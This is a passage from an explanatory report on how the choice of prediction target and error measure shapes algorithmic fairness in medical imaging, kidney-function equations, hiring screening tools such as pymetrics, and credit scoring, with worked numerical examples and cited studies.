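Predicting benefit directly can create a new problem. Some lung-cancer models predict who will develop the disease, while another predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. If early detection would save two people, one for another 20 years and the other for 15, the life-years model ranks the person who would gain 20 years higher. Black Americans have shorter life expectancies on average, which researchers attribute to factors such as income and where people live, so this target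 could give them lower priority because of those disadvantages. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, separate whether a label measures what it claims to measure from whether that is the right thing to measure. By that distinction, a label for years of life gained might be accurate but still be the wrong target.

### Knee pain: the radiologist's grade or the patient's report

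Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis on a five-level scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Their extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, which would suggest psychological or social support. It could also come from physical damage in the knee that the grade doesn't measure, which would suggest physiotherapy, drugs or surgery.

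*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) discusses a study in which Pierson and colleagues built an algorithm specifically to remedy a disparity of this kind. They trained a neural network mainly to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays alone. Pain is subjective, but the network had no information about a patient's mood, job or home life.

The data came from 4,172 US patients who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' average pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers kept 1,295 of the patients out of the network's training. Within this group, they compared patients with equally severe arthritis, first by the radiologist's grade and then by the network's prediction.

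| Patients compared | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Same network prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also explained more of the differences in pain by income and education. An X-ray can contain clues to a patient's race, so the network might have predicted more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage. But the researchers found that its predictions tracked pain better than the grade did even within racial groups. Among patients who started with equal pain, those with worse scores from the network were also more likely to be in severe pain later.

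The composition of the training data mattered too. When the researchers removed every Black patient from it, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times when it was trained on equally large but diverse sets.

Changing the label changes which cases look like mistakes. Suppose a patient in severe pain has an X-ray with a mild grade. The reading counts as correct if the grade is the label, and the pain needs another explanation, but if the label is the patient's reported pain, the radiologist may have missed something. Neither label fully measures disease. A damaged knee may not hurt, and 57% of the racial gap in pain remained after the researchers accounted for the network's predictions.

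The researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with both severe pain and severe arthritis. Under the radiologist's grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. The share rose to 22% when the researchers used the network's prediction instead and kept the total number of knees rated severe the same. Black patients in the data were less likely than others to have knee surgery and more likely to take opioids, so the difference could matter. But the simulation doesn't show that the additional patients would benefit from an operation, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network had used. The network's predictions are also a weak basis for deciding on one person's surgery, because they accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade.

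### Sick patients labelled healthy

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) kept the usual labels but changed which error it counted. The researchers trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and on a combination of all three, which contained 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The average AUC, which developers usually report for all patients together, was a respectable 0.81 to 0.86.

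Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues then looked at how often the models labeled sick patients "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. They call this error underdiagnosis and describe it as a false positive for "no finding", which is the same as a false negative for disease. If a hospital used such a model to sort patients by urgency, these patients would go to the back of the queue. The researchers argue that diagnosing the wrong disease is often less harmful, because the patient still sees a doctor who can correct the mistake.

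In the only collection that recorded race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Combining categories revealed differences that separate figures for each would not have shown. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

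The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer healthy patients wrongly labelled as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues say this is consistent only with selective underdiagnosis, because random noise would have increased both errors. But a single threshold can produce the same pattern if disease is rarer in one group, which is the infra-marginality problem that Corbett-Davies and Goel raised about COMPAS. The effect can be large. Coots and colleagues show that screening everyone with an estimated lung-cancer risk above 2% would miss 44% of Hispanic people with the disease and 10% of Black people.

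Another measure in the X-ray study suggests that differences in how common disease is do matter. Among patients whom the models labelled healthy, the share who were actually sick tended to be lower for women than for men and lower for young people than for older people. The ranking of the groups reversed. To see how, suppose that 100 of 1,000 young patients and 600 of 1,000 older patients are sick:

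| | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 600 |
| Sick patients labelled healthy | 40 | 120 |
| Healthy patients labelled healthy | 810 | 320 |
| Share of sick patients whom the model misses | 40% | 20% |
| Share of "healthy" labels that are wrong | 5% | 27% |

The model is twice as likely to miss a sick patient who is young, but its "healthy" labels are much less likely to be wrong for young patients. As in the COMPAS dispute, the first error rate matters more to the people the model misjudges, and the second to the professional who uses its output.

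In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest several reasons: the test data contained few images from the oldest patients, the hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, and "no finding" referred to a different set of diseases there. Because of that last difference, an underdiagnosis in this collection was a different kind of error.

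The labels are uncertain. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had tested whether the software worked equally well for every group. If radiologists missed disease in some patients, the true underdiagnosis rates could be higher than the published rates.

Newer models have not eliminated these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) applied the same measure to a model trained on images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

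### Revising the kidney equation

Doctors usually estimate kidney function instead of measuring it directly. They calculate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood, from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Two widely used equations also included race, and produced a higher estimate for a Black patient than for an otherwise identical white patient. In the US, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to about 20. If the race adjustment adds 16%, it raises a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so the patient can't start building up waiting time until their kidneys get worse.

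The equations' developers treated error as the difference between estimated and measured GFR, and they included race to make the estimates accurate for both groups. Critics worried about a different error, delayed care for someone who needed it. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force that recommended a race-neutral equation, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024) recounts. In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, required transplant programmes to use race-neutral estimates for new patients on the waiting list.

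That rule didn't help Black patients who were already on the list, but centres have also had to correct those patients' waiting times. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) followed the correction at one centre, where 274 Black patients were eligible:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received additional waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
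| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Patients who were credited with extra waiting time gained an average of 2.7 years, and one gained 21. These corrections are large compared with the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor, which was five years in 2021. But almost as many patients received no extra time because they couldn't document when their kidney function had crossed the threshold. A remedy that depends on old test results is least useful to people who had little access to testing. The study covers one centre and measures waiting time, so it can't show how many more Black patients received a kidney.

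The old equations also can't account for most of the inequality in transplants. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise* (2024) used a national registry to follow 98,561 people after they joined the waiting list. Within five years, about 76% of white candidates had received a transplant, compared with 58% of Black, 58% of Hispanic and 56% of Asian candidates. The equations adjusted estimates only for Black patients, so something else must explain the similar rates for Hispanic and Asian candidates.

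### When including race corrects for missing information

Coots and colleagues argue that the old kidney equations were largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients, and that simply dropping the race adjustment makes Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. This may get them a transplant sooner, but doctors also use the equations to diagnose kidney disease and choose treatments, so underestimating kidney function can lead to unnecessary treatment. If policymakers want more transplants for Black patients, Coots and colleagues would rather they debate that goal openly than pursue it through a less accurate equation. Researchers have since avoided much of this conflict by replacing race with cystatin C, a substance in the blood, which gives approximately calibrated estimates for both groups.

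Many other predictions have no such test, and race may then stand in for information missing from the records. Suppose 20% of patients have a family history of a disease, which raises their risk from 2% to 10%. Doctors record that history for 90% of the white patients who have it but only 50% of the Black patients. Among patients with no recorded history, the risk is then 2.2% for white patients and 2.9% for Black patients. If nine in ten patients are white, a model that doesn't use race would estimate about 2.3% for both groups. With a screening threshold of 2.5%, it would exclude these Black patients even though their risk is high enough to qualify.

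This argument works when the inputs are incomplete and the outcome is sound. If the outcome itself is biased, adding race can reproduce the bias, as it would in a model of medical spending. A similar risk arises when the patients in the data are unrepresentative. An American Heart Association score for hospital patients with heart failure predicts a lower risk of death for Black patients, because fewer of them died in the data used to build it. One possible reason is that Black patients who reached the cardiology service had better access to care than Black patients in general. Coots and colleagues warn that the score could underestimate the risk to Black patients at hospitals that serve poorer communities.

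Removing race from a calculator also needs testing. One calculator, which predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can safely attempt a vaginal birth, used to give Black and Hispanic women lower chances of success. Critics feared that doctors would steer these women towards further surgery. The calculator's developers released a version without race that was about as accurate overall, but they did not report its accuracy for each racial group, so it is unclear whether Black and Hispanic women now get better advice.

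The benefit of including race may also be smaller than accuracy figures suggest. Coots and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race and found that 94% of people would get the same screening recommendation from both. Most of the others had risks near the screening threshold, where the net benefit of screening is close to zero. Including race raised the estimated net benefit of screening by only 0.2%. That estimate leaves out possible harms from using race, such as stigma or encouraging doctors to see racial differences as biological.

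## Hiring records: what screening tools did to real applicants

An employer has no outcome data for the people it turned away, whereas a hospital may hold several outcomes for the same patient. The employer's records do show which applicants a screening tool let through, and a vendor's records can show whether the same people were screened out everywhere they applied. Employers mostly use these tools early in hiring to decide which applications a recruiter will consider. Being recommended helps the applicant, so a false negative is a suitable person whom the model rejects.

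### Whose judgement a hiring target copies

Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments. Eight of them built their models from data on a client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose what to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. Most of the possible targets record somebody's opinion of a worker.

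| Target | Whose judgement it copies | Who can lose out without counting as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Being chosen for an interview | Recruiters who read earlier applications | Good applicants of a kind recruiters tend to reject |
| Being hired after an interview | Interviewers and hiring managers | People who interview badly but would work well |
| Performance rating | The managers who wrote the reviews | People like those whom managers underrate |
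| Retention | Workers who chose to stay and managers who chose whom to dismiss | People like good workers who left because of bad treatment |
| Resemblance to current staff | Everyone who hired and kept those staff | Capable people who are unlike them |

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes a common shortcut that makes the selective-labels problem worse. The developer wants to predict who would be hired if interviewed, but has no outcome for people who weren't interviewed, so records them all as failures. The model then learns the recruiters' past rejections as if they were facts about the applicants.

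In an early case, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to choose applicants for interview and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A blot on the profession* that the program inferred race from surname and birthplace, and that women and people from racial minorities were less likely to be interviewed, whatever their academic record. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. After the Commission for Racial Equality reported in February 1988, the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, 1988).

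The program made few errors when judged against the panel's decisions, and a fairer program would have appeared less accurate by that measure. Comparing medical schools would not have exposed the problem either, because *A Blot on the Profession* reports that 12% of students at St George's had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

Amazon began building a tool to rate résumés in 2014, using ten years of past applications, most of them from men. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected for those terms but could not rule out that the models would find others, and had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations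 but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

### How pymetrics turned games into recommendations

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a screening tool in real use. It examines pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not veto the findings.

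Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as altruism, planning and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics collects game results from at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer. It trains the model to distinguish these people, the positive examples, from random profiles in its database, the negative examples. The model then scores each new applicant between 0 and 1. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation, although some employers sort applicants into more levels.

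The model is therefore trained to look for people who resemble chosen members of staff, and the employer influences it mainly by choosing them. The random profiles may include people who would do the job very well, but nobody has tried them in it, and training treats a high score for any of them as a mistake.

On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 41.8% as rejected, because a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at people the model had not recommended. The study doesn't include the employers' final decisions.

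### Why pooled results looked better

Researchers from pymetrics had combined applications to all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90.

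But federal guidelines apply the rule to each job, and an average across jobs can hide a large gap in one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The gap can disappear even if the tool never favours Black applicants, as long as more of them apply for the job with the higher pass rate:

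| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 560 of 800 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.03 |

When the researchers tested positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%). Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. If the screening tools had recommended every group for those positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

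A position counted as having adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and had a gap too large to put down to chance. The researchers also applied a stricter statistical standard because they were testing hundreds of positions, some of which would appear to show adverse impact by chance. Without the stricter standard, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 10.62% to 17.6%.

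The significance test makes it hard to detect harm to a small group. Suppose a model recommends 290 of 500 white applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance with only 30 Black applicants, so the position would not count.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. This is likely true of the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to report their race. Many applicants also lived outside the US, so US law may not apply to some of the positions that failed this US test.

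Pymetrics tried to remove bias from its models before employers used them, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that it constrained seven models for this purpose. The remaining gaps may partly exist because real applicants for a position differed from the people in the test data. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

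### The same people, rejected again

Someone who applies to four companies that use pymetrics may be judged on the same game results each time, because the vendor stores them and reuses them for 330 days. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one employer would get an identical score from another that used the same model. Few people applied to two employers that shared a model, but different models can also weigh the same results in similar ways.

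Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers did this calculation more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate, and for every number of applications they found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 20 people) were rejected from all ten. This is the study's best-known figure on repeated rejection, but the figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, although they may have encountered other pymetrics-like tools elsewhere.

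To find out whether these applicants could have succeeded by applying more widely, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each would have been recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated applications to jobs that attracted some of the same applicants. Applicants needed 25 such applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, but would have needed only ten if the decisions had been independent.

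No employer can see this harm in its own error rate. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to the same four employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them:

| | Employers make independent mistakes | Employers share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer's false negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong rejections in total | 800 | 800 |
| People whom no employer wrongly rejects | 410 | 800 |
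| People whom all four wrongly reject | About 2 | 200 |

The shared model does not make more mistakes, and more people experience none. But most applicants need only one job, and 200 people cannot get any of these four. Each employer could reduce its false negative rate without knowing that the remaining mistakes all fell on people its competitors had also rejected. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

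The vendor is usually the only organisation that can link the applications one person sends to different employers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain this data. Large US employers file reports on the make-up of their workforce, but these do not track individuals, so they cannot show whether several employers rejected the same person.

It is harder to say how much of the repeated rejection results from employers sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and his co-authors designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and employers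 deciding separately would still tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not separate that effect from that of a shared vendor.

### Learning about applicants whom recruiters rarely interview

A model trained on past hiring has little evidence about people whom recruiters seldom interviewed, and if it ranks them low, the employer never collects more evidence about them. Li and colleagues tested a way to break this loop using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and 90% of its interviews did not lead to a hire.

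The researchers compared two algorithms. Both estimate an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, which means receiving an offer and accepting it. The conventional algorithm picks the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The bonus is larger for applicants whose background is unusual in the training data. If one applicant has an estimated chance of 12% with a bonus of 2 points, and another has 10% with a bonus of 8, the conventional algorithm ranks the first higher and the exploring algorithm ranks the second higher. The company also learns more about similar people by interviewing the second applicant. After every 100 applicants, the researchers updated each algorithm with the results of the people it had selected.

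| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Both algorithms appear to find far more people the company would hire than its recruiters did, but the conventional one would have cut the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. Whether an algorithm widens or narrows the racial gap therefore depends on its design, even when the company, applicants and target are the same.

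The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues filled the gaps using interviewed applicants with similar recorded traits, which assumes that the outcomes are missing at random. They could test this assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been spotting talent that wasn't in the records, the strictest should have chosen the strongest interviewees, but the applicants they chose were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by other recruiters.

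The results were similar among applicants who were interviewed, for whom nothing had to be estimated. When the conventional algorithm and a model of the recruiters' preferences ranked applicants differently, the company hired 17–20% of those the algorithm ranked higher and 5–8% of those the recruiter model ranked higher.

Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm lowered the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, with a small loss of quality. A quota performed worse. When the researchers made the conventional algorithm match the mix of applicants in every batch of 100, only about 10% of the applicants it chose would have been hired. They attribute this to the rigid batches, which forced the algorithm to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant at a time, however strong the candidates were. A more flexible quota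 might have done better.

The company never used either algorithm to choose interviewees, and each algorithm could learn only from applicants whom both it and the recruiters had selected for an interview. The researchers saw no clear sign that either algorithm was learning over the 16 months studied. The greater diversity came from the bonus, which shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the diversity would last only if the new interviewees did well. In simulations where Black applicants became steadily stronger, the exploring algorithm adjusted to the change much sooner than the conventional one.

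Both algorithms also use the company's own judgment of whom to hire as their standard. If its interviewers undervalue some applicants, the algorithms will rate those people as poor choices. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 people in their training data. Among those workers, higher scores from the algorithms tended to be weakly associated with better ratings, while the recruiters' preferences were, if anything, associated with worse ones.

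### Compared with whom?

According to Stanford HAI's summary, the pymetrics tools "increase racial bias". The study can't establish an increase, because it has no record of how human screeners would have treated the same applicants. An employer deciding whether to keep the tools needs to compare them with whatever would replace them.

Human screeners are not a neutral standard. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. Kline and his co-authors estimated that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for 7% of the positions in their experiment. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10.62% for pymetrics. The fictitious applicants were otherwise equivalent, so a gap in how employers treated them is evidence of discrimination, while a gap in pymetrics game scores could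 have several causes. Researchers test language models by changing the name on an application, but that would reveal nothing about the games, which don't use names.

The four-fifths rule does not settle the choice either, because the recruiters, the exploring algorithm and the conventional algorithm all fail it on the pooled figures in Li and colleagues' data. Recruiters interviewed Black applicants at about half the rate of white applicants. The exploring algorithm would have interviewed Asian applicants at less than half the rate of Black applicants. The conventional algorithm fails by the widest margin.

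Some newer tools gather information and leave the decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews. Applicants interviewed by the AI agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that these applicants were also more likely to start work and to stay for the short period measured. Only some of those hired had performance records, and these showed no meaningful difference between the groups.

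A fairer shortlist may not lead to fairer hiring. In simulations for *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), shortlists with equal numbers of men and women led to hires split 45% to 55%. Studies that examine only recommendations, such as the pymetrics study, can miss gaps that managers later create or close.

### What nobody knows about rejected applicants

Selection rates also don't show whether a rejection was a mistake. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. If 60 people in each group could do the job, the tool has wrongly rejected at least 18 suitable Black applicants. If only 42 of the Black applicants could do it, perhaps because the others lacked a qualification the job really requires, the tool may have made no mistakes. The selection records are the same in both cases. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that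 they can't tell how well the models identify good workers, or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

An employer can learn more by giving a chance to some of the people it would normally reject. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, by the economist Bo Cowgill, reports a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm trained to predict who would pass the company's interviews overrode experienced screeners in randomly chosen cases. Some applicants whom the screeners would have rejected therefore got an interview, and the company could see how they did. It still learned nothing about people whom both the screeners and the algorithm rejected, and its own interviewers decided who passed.

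## Credit records: thin files and loans that were never made

Researchers can learn more about refused borrowers than about rejected job applicants, because US credit bureaus collect records of people's cards, car loans and mortgages from many lenders. Researchers can't know whether someone would have repaid a mortgage they were refused, but they can use bureau data to check whether that person kept up with a car loan. These records are less informative about people who have borrowed little, who are more often poor or from a minority group.

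### How default became the target

In the 1950s and 1960s, individual loan officers mostly decided who was creditworthy. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, note that this left room for personal prejudice. Some lenders also had policies that openly disadvantaged women, such as a rule that a single woman needed a male co-signer for a mortgage. Congress banned discrimination by sex or marital status in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Scoring formulas already existed, but few lenders had used them systematically.

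Standard credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within two years, which serves as a stand-in for creditworthiness (Blattner and Nelson, 2021, *How Costly is Noise?*). Lenders can read this outcome from bureau records, and it is closely related to their losses. Kumar and colleagues report that, as of 2022, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores in court as a form of disparate impact. Regulators interpreted business necessity generously, and lenders could credibly argue that scores got more credit to minority applicants than other methods did.

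Counting defaults captures the harm of a loan that the borrower can't repay. It misses the harm of refusing someone creditworthy, because lenders observe repayment only on loans that were made, a problem known as selective labels. Discrimination law focuses much more on these mistaken refusals than on loans to people who can't repay them.

An overpriced loan can look like a success if the borrower repays it. Suppose two people each borrow $10,000 for a year with a 5% risk of default, one at 10% interest and the other at 18%. If both repay in full at the end of the year, a model that rated them low-risk was right about both, although the second paid $800 more for the same risk. A borrower who keeps up payments by skipping medicine also counts as a success, as does one who takes out a payday loan to pay the bank. If that borrower then defaults on the payday loan, the default may never appear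 in the main credit bureaus' records.

### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders use the term *reject inference* for estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people with nearly identical files applied to a bank. Its loan officers approved 600, of whom 30 defaulted, and refused 400. The bank now wants to automate the decision and will approve everyone with such a file if fewer than 8% of them would default.

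| Assumption about the 400 refused applicants | Their estimated defaults | Default rate for all 1,000 | Bank's new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As likely to default as approved applicants | 20 | 5% | Approve |
| Twice as likely | 40 | 7% | Approve |
| Four times as likely | 80 | 11% | Refuse |
| All would default | 400 | 43% | Refuse |

Many analysts leave refused applicants out, which gives the same 5% estimate as the first row. The last row resembles the hiring shortcut of recording everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. The bank's own loan records don't show which row is right.

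Blattner and Nelson used refused applicants' other debts to estimate how many would have defaulted. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants in their data had at least one other loan or card. The researchers counted a refused applicant as a defaulter if that person fell 90 days behind on a card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years. If 12% of the 400 people in the example fell that far behind, the bank would estimate 48 defaults and an overall default rate of 7.8%, just low enough for it to lend.

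That estimate still depends on a definition. Counting a single missed card payment would catch more of the people who default on mortgages, but also flag many who don't. People may also put some debts ahead of others, for instance by skipping a card payment to keep their home.

Their second method relied on the timing of bank examinations. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators check whether banks lend throughout their local communities, and banks tend to lend more in poorer areas shortly before an examination. If a bank makes 10 more loans than usual and sees three more defaults, the applicants it would normally have narrowly refused have a default rate of about 30%. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority borrowers they only just approved should have defaulted less often than other marginal borrowers. In the actual data, the default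 rates for marginal borrowers were 6.9% for minorities and 6.3% for others. But the method reveals little about applicants far below the approval cutoff, whom banks refuse even before an examination.

### Why credit scores are less accurate for some groups

A score can be *biased* against a group, rating its members as riskier on average than they are. It can also be *noisy*, with larger errors in both directions for individuals, even if it is right on average. Blattner and Nelson studied noise using anonymised TransUnion credit records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records and a marketing database. They estimated race from names and addresses and combined all minorities into one group. They classified applicants as low-income if their estimated income was in the bottom quarter.

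When VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was tested on both approved and refused mortgage applicants, its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

The accuracy gap may come from how developers fit the models, since lenders can't legally use race and minorities are a small part of the data. To test this, the researchers trained their own default models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. The gap barely changed when they fit a separate model for each group or reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally. The training data included about 84,000 minority applicants, which was enough to learn from, but the models had too little information about each one.

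The credit score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made later defaults harder to predict. Differences in file thickness, past defaults and types of loan accounted for 46–53% of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants.

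The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Some lenders may not report first defaults, or minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable earnings, making their defaults harder to predict. The researchers tested the first explanation by adding payday-loan records to their models, but the gap did not shrink.

They then simulated how noise affects mortgage approvals. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of others. Making scores equally precise for both groups would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from approving people whom a lender who knew their risk would have accepted. The rest of the gap would remain because the simulation leaves other differences, including those in default risk, unchanged.

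For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points. More precise scores would help some of them but also show that others are too risky. According to the paper's abstract, equal precision could cut disparities in approval rates for disadvantaged groups by about half, but this is true for minority applicants and not for low-income ones.

The simulation assumes a competitive market and bell-shaped distributions of risk and noise, so these figures are rough. Another simulation gave lenders only the credit score, without other information such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. This widened the gaps in wrongful refusals, so a lender that automates by relying on the score alone could make them worse.

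These accuracy figures exclude people without a credit score. The CFPB has estimated that 11% of US consumers have no score, and that these consumers are disproportionately young, poor or from minority groups.

### Who gains from machine learning

If thin files are the problem, a better algorithm can help only to a limited extent, and its benefits may be uneven. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default on US mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their model of the mortgage market, machine learning also widened differences in interest rates, both between and within groups.

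They considered two explanations. A machine-learning model might combine permitted variables to work out a borrower's race, or it might be flexible enough to find patterns that a traditional model misses. They attributed most of the effect to flexibility. Suppose a traditional model gives every borrower with a certain kind of file a 5% risk of default, and a better model correctly divides them into groups with 3% and 7% risks. If 60% of the white borrowers and 40% of the Black borrowers are in the safer group, a larger share of white borrowers gains, even if the model learns nothing about race. Removing variables that reveal race would not prevent this.

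A newer audit by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) measured profit instead of default, using about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that these borrowers paid relatively little for their risk. The researchers traced the difference to miscalibration. For example, if a model predicts that 8% of a group will default and 10% do, the lender will charge that group too little.

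This is consistent with the findings of Fuster and colleagues, because Black borrowers could pay higher rates on average and still pay less than their recorded risk would justify. The audit also covers only people who got loans, and an average profit can't show whether the safest borrowers in a group paid too much.

### Searching for a fairer model

Model multiplicity, where equally accurate models make different mistakes, can help a minority. Suppose two models each misjudge 100 of the same 1,000 applicants, so both are 90% accurate. The first wrongly refuses 30 creditworthy minority applicants, while the second wrongly refuses 15 and makes more of its mistakes among other applicants. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of this multiplicity, nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that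 firms should have a duty to look for one.

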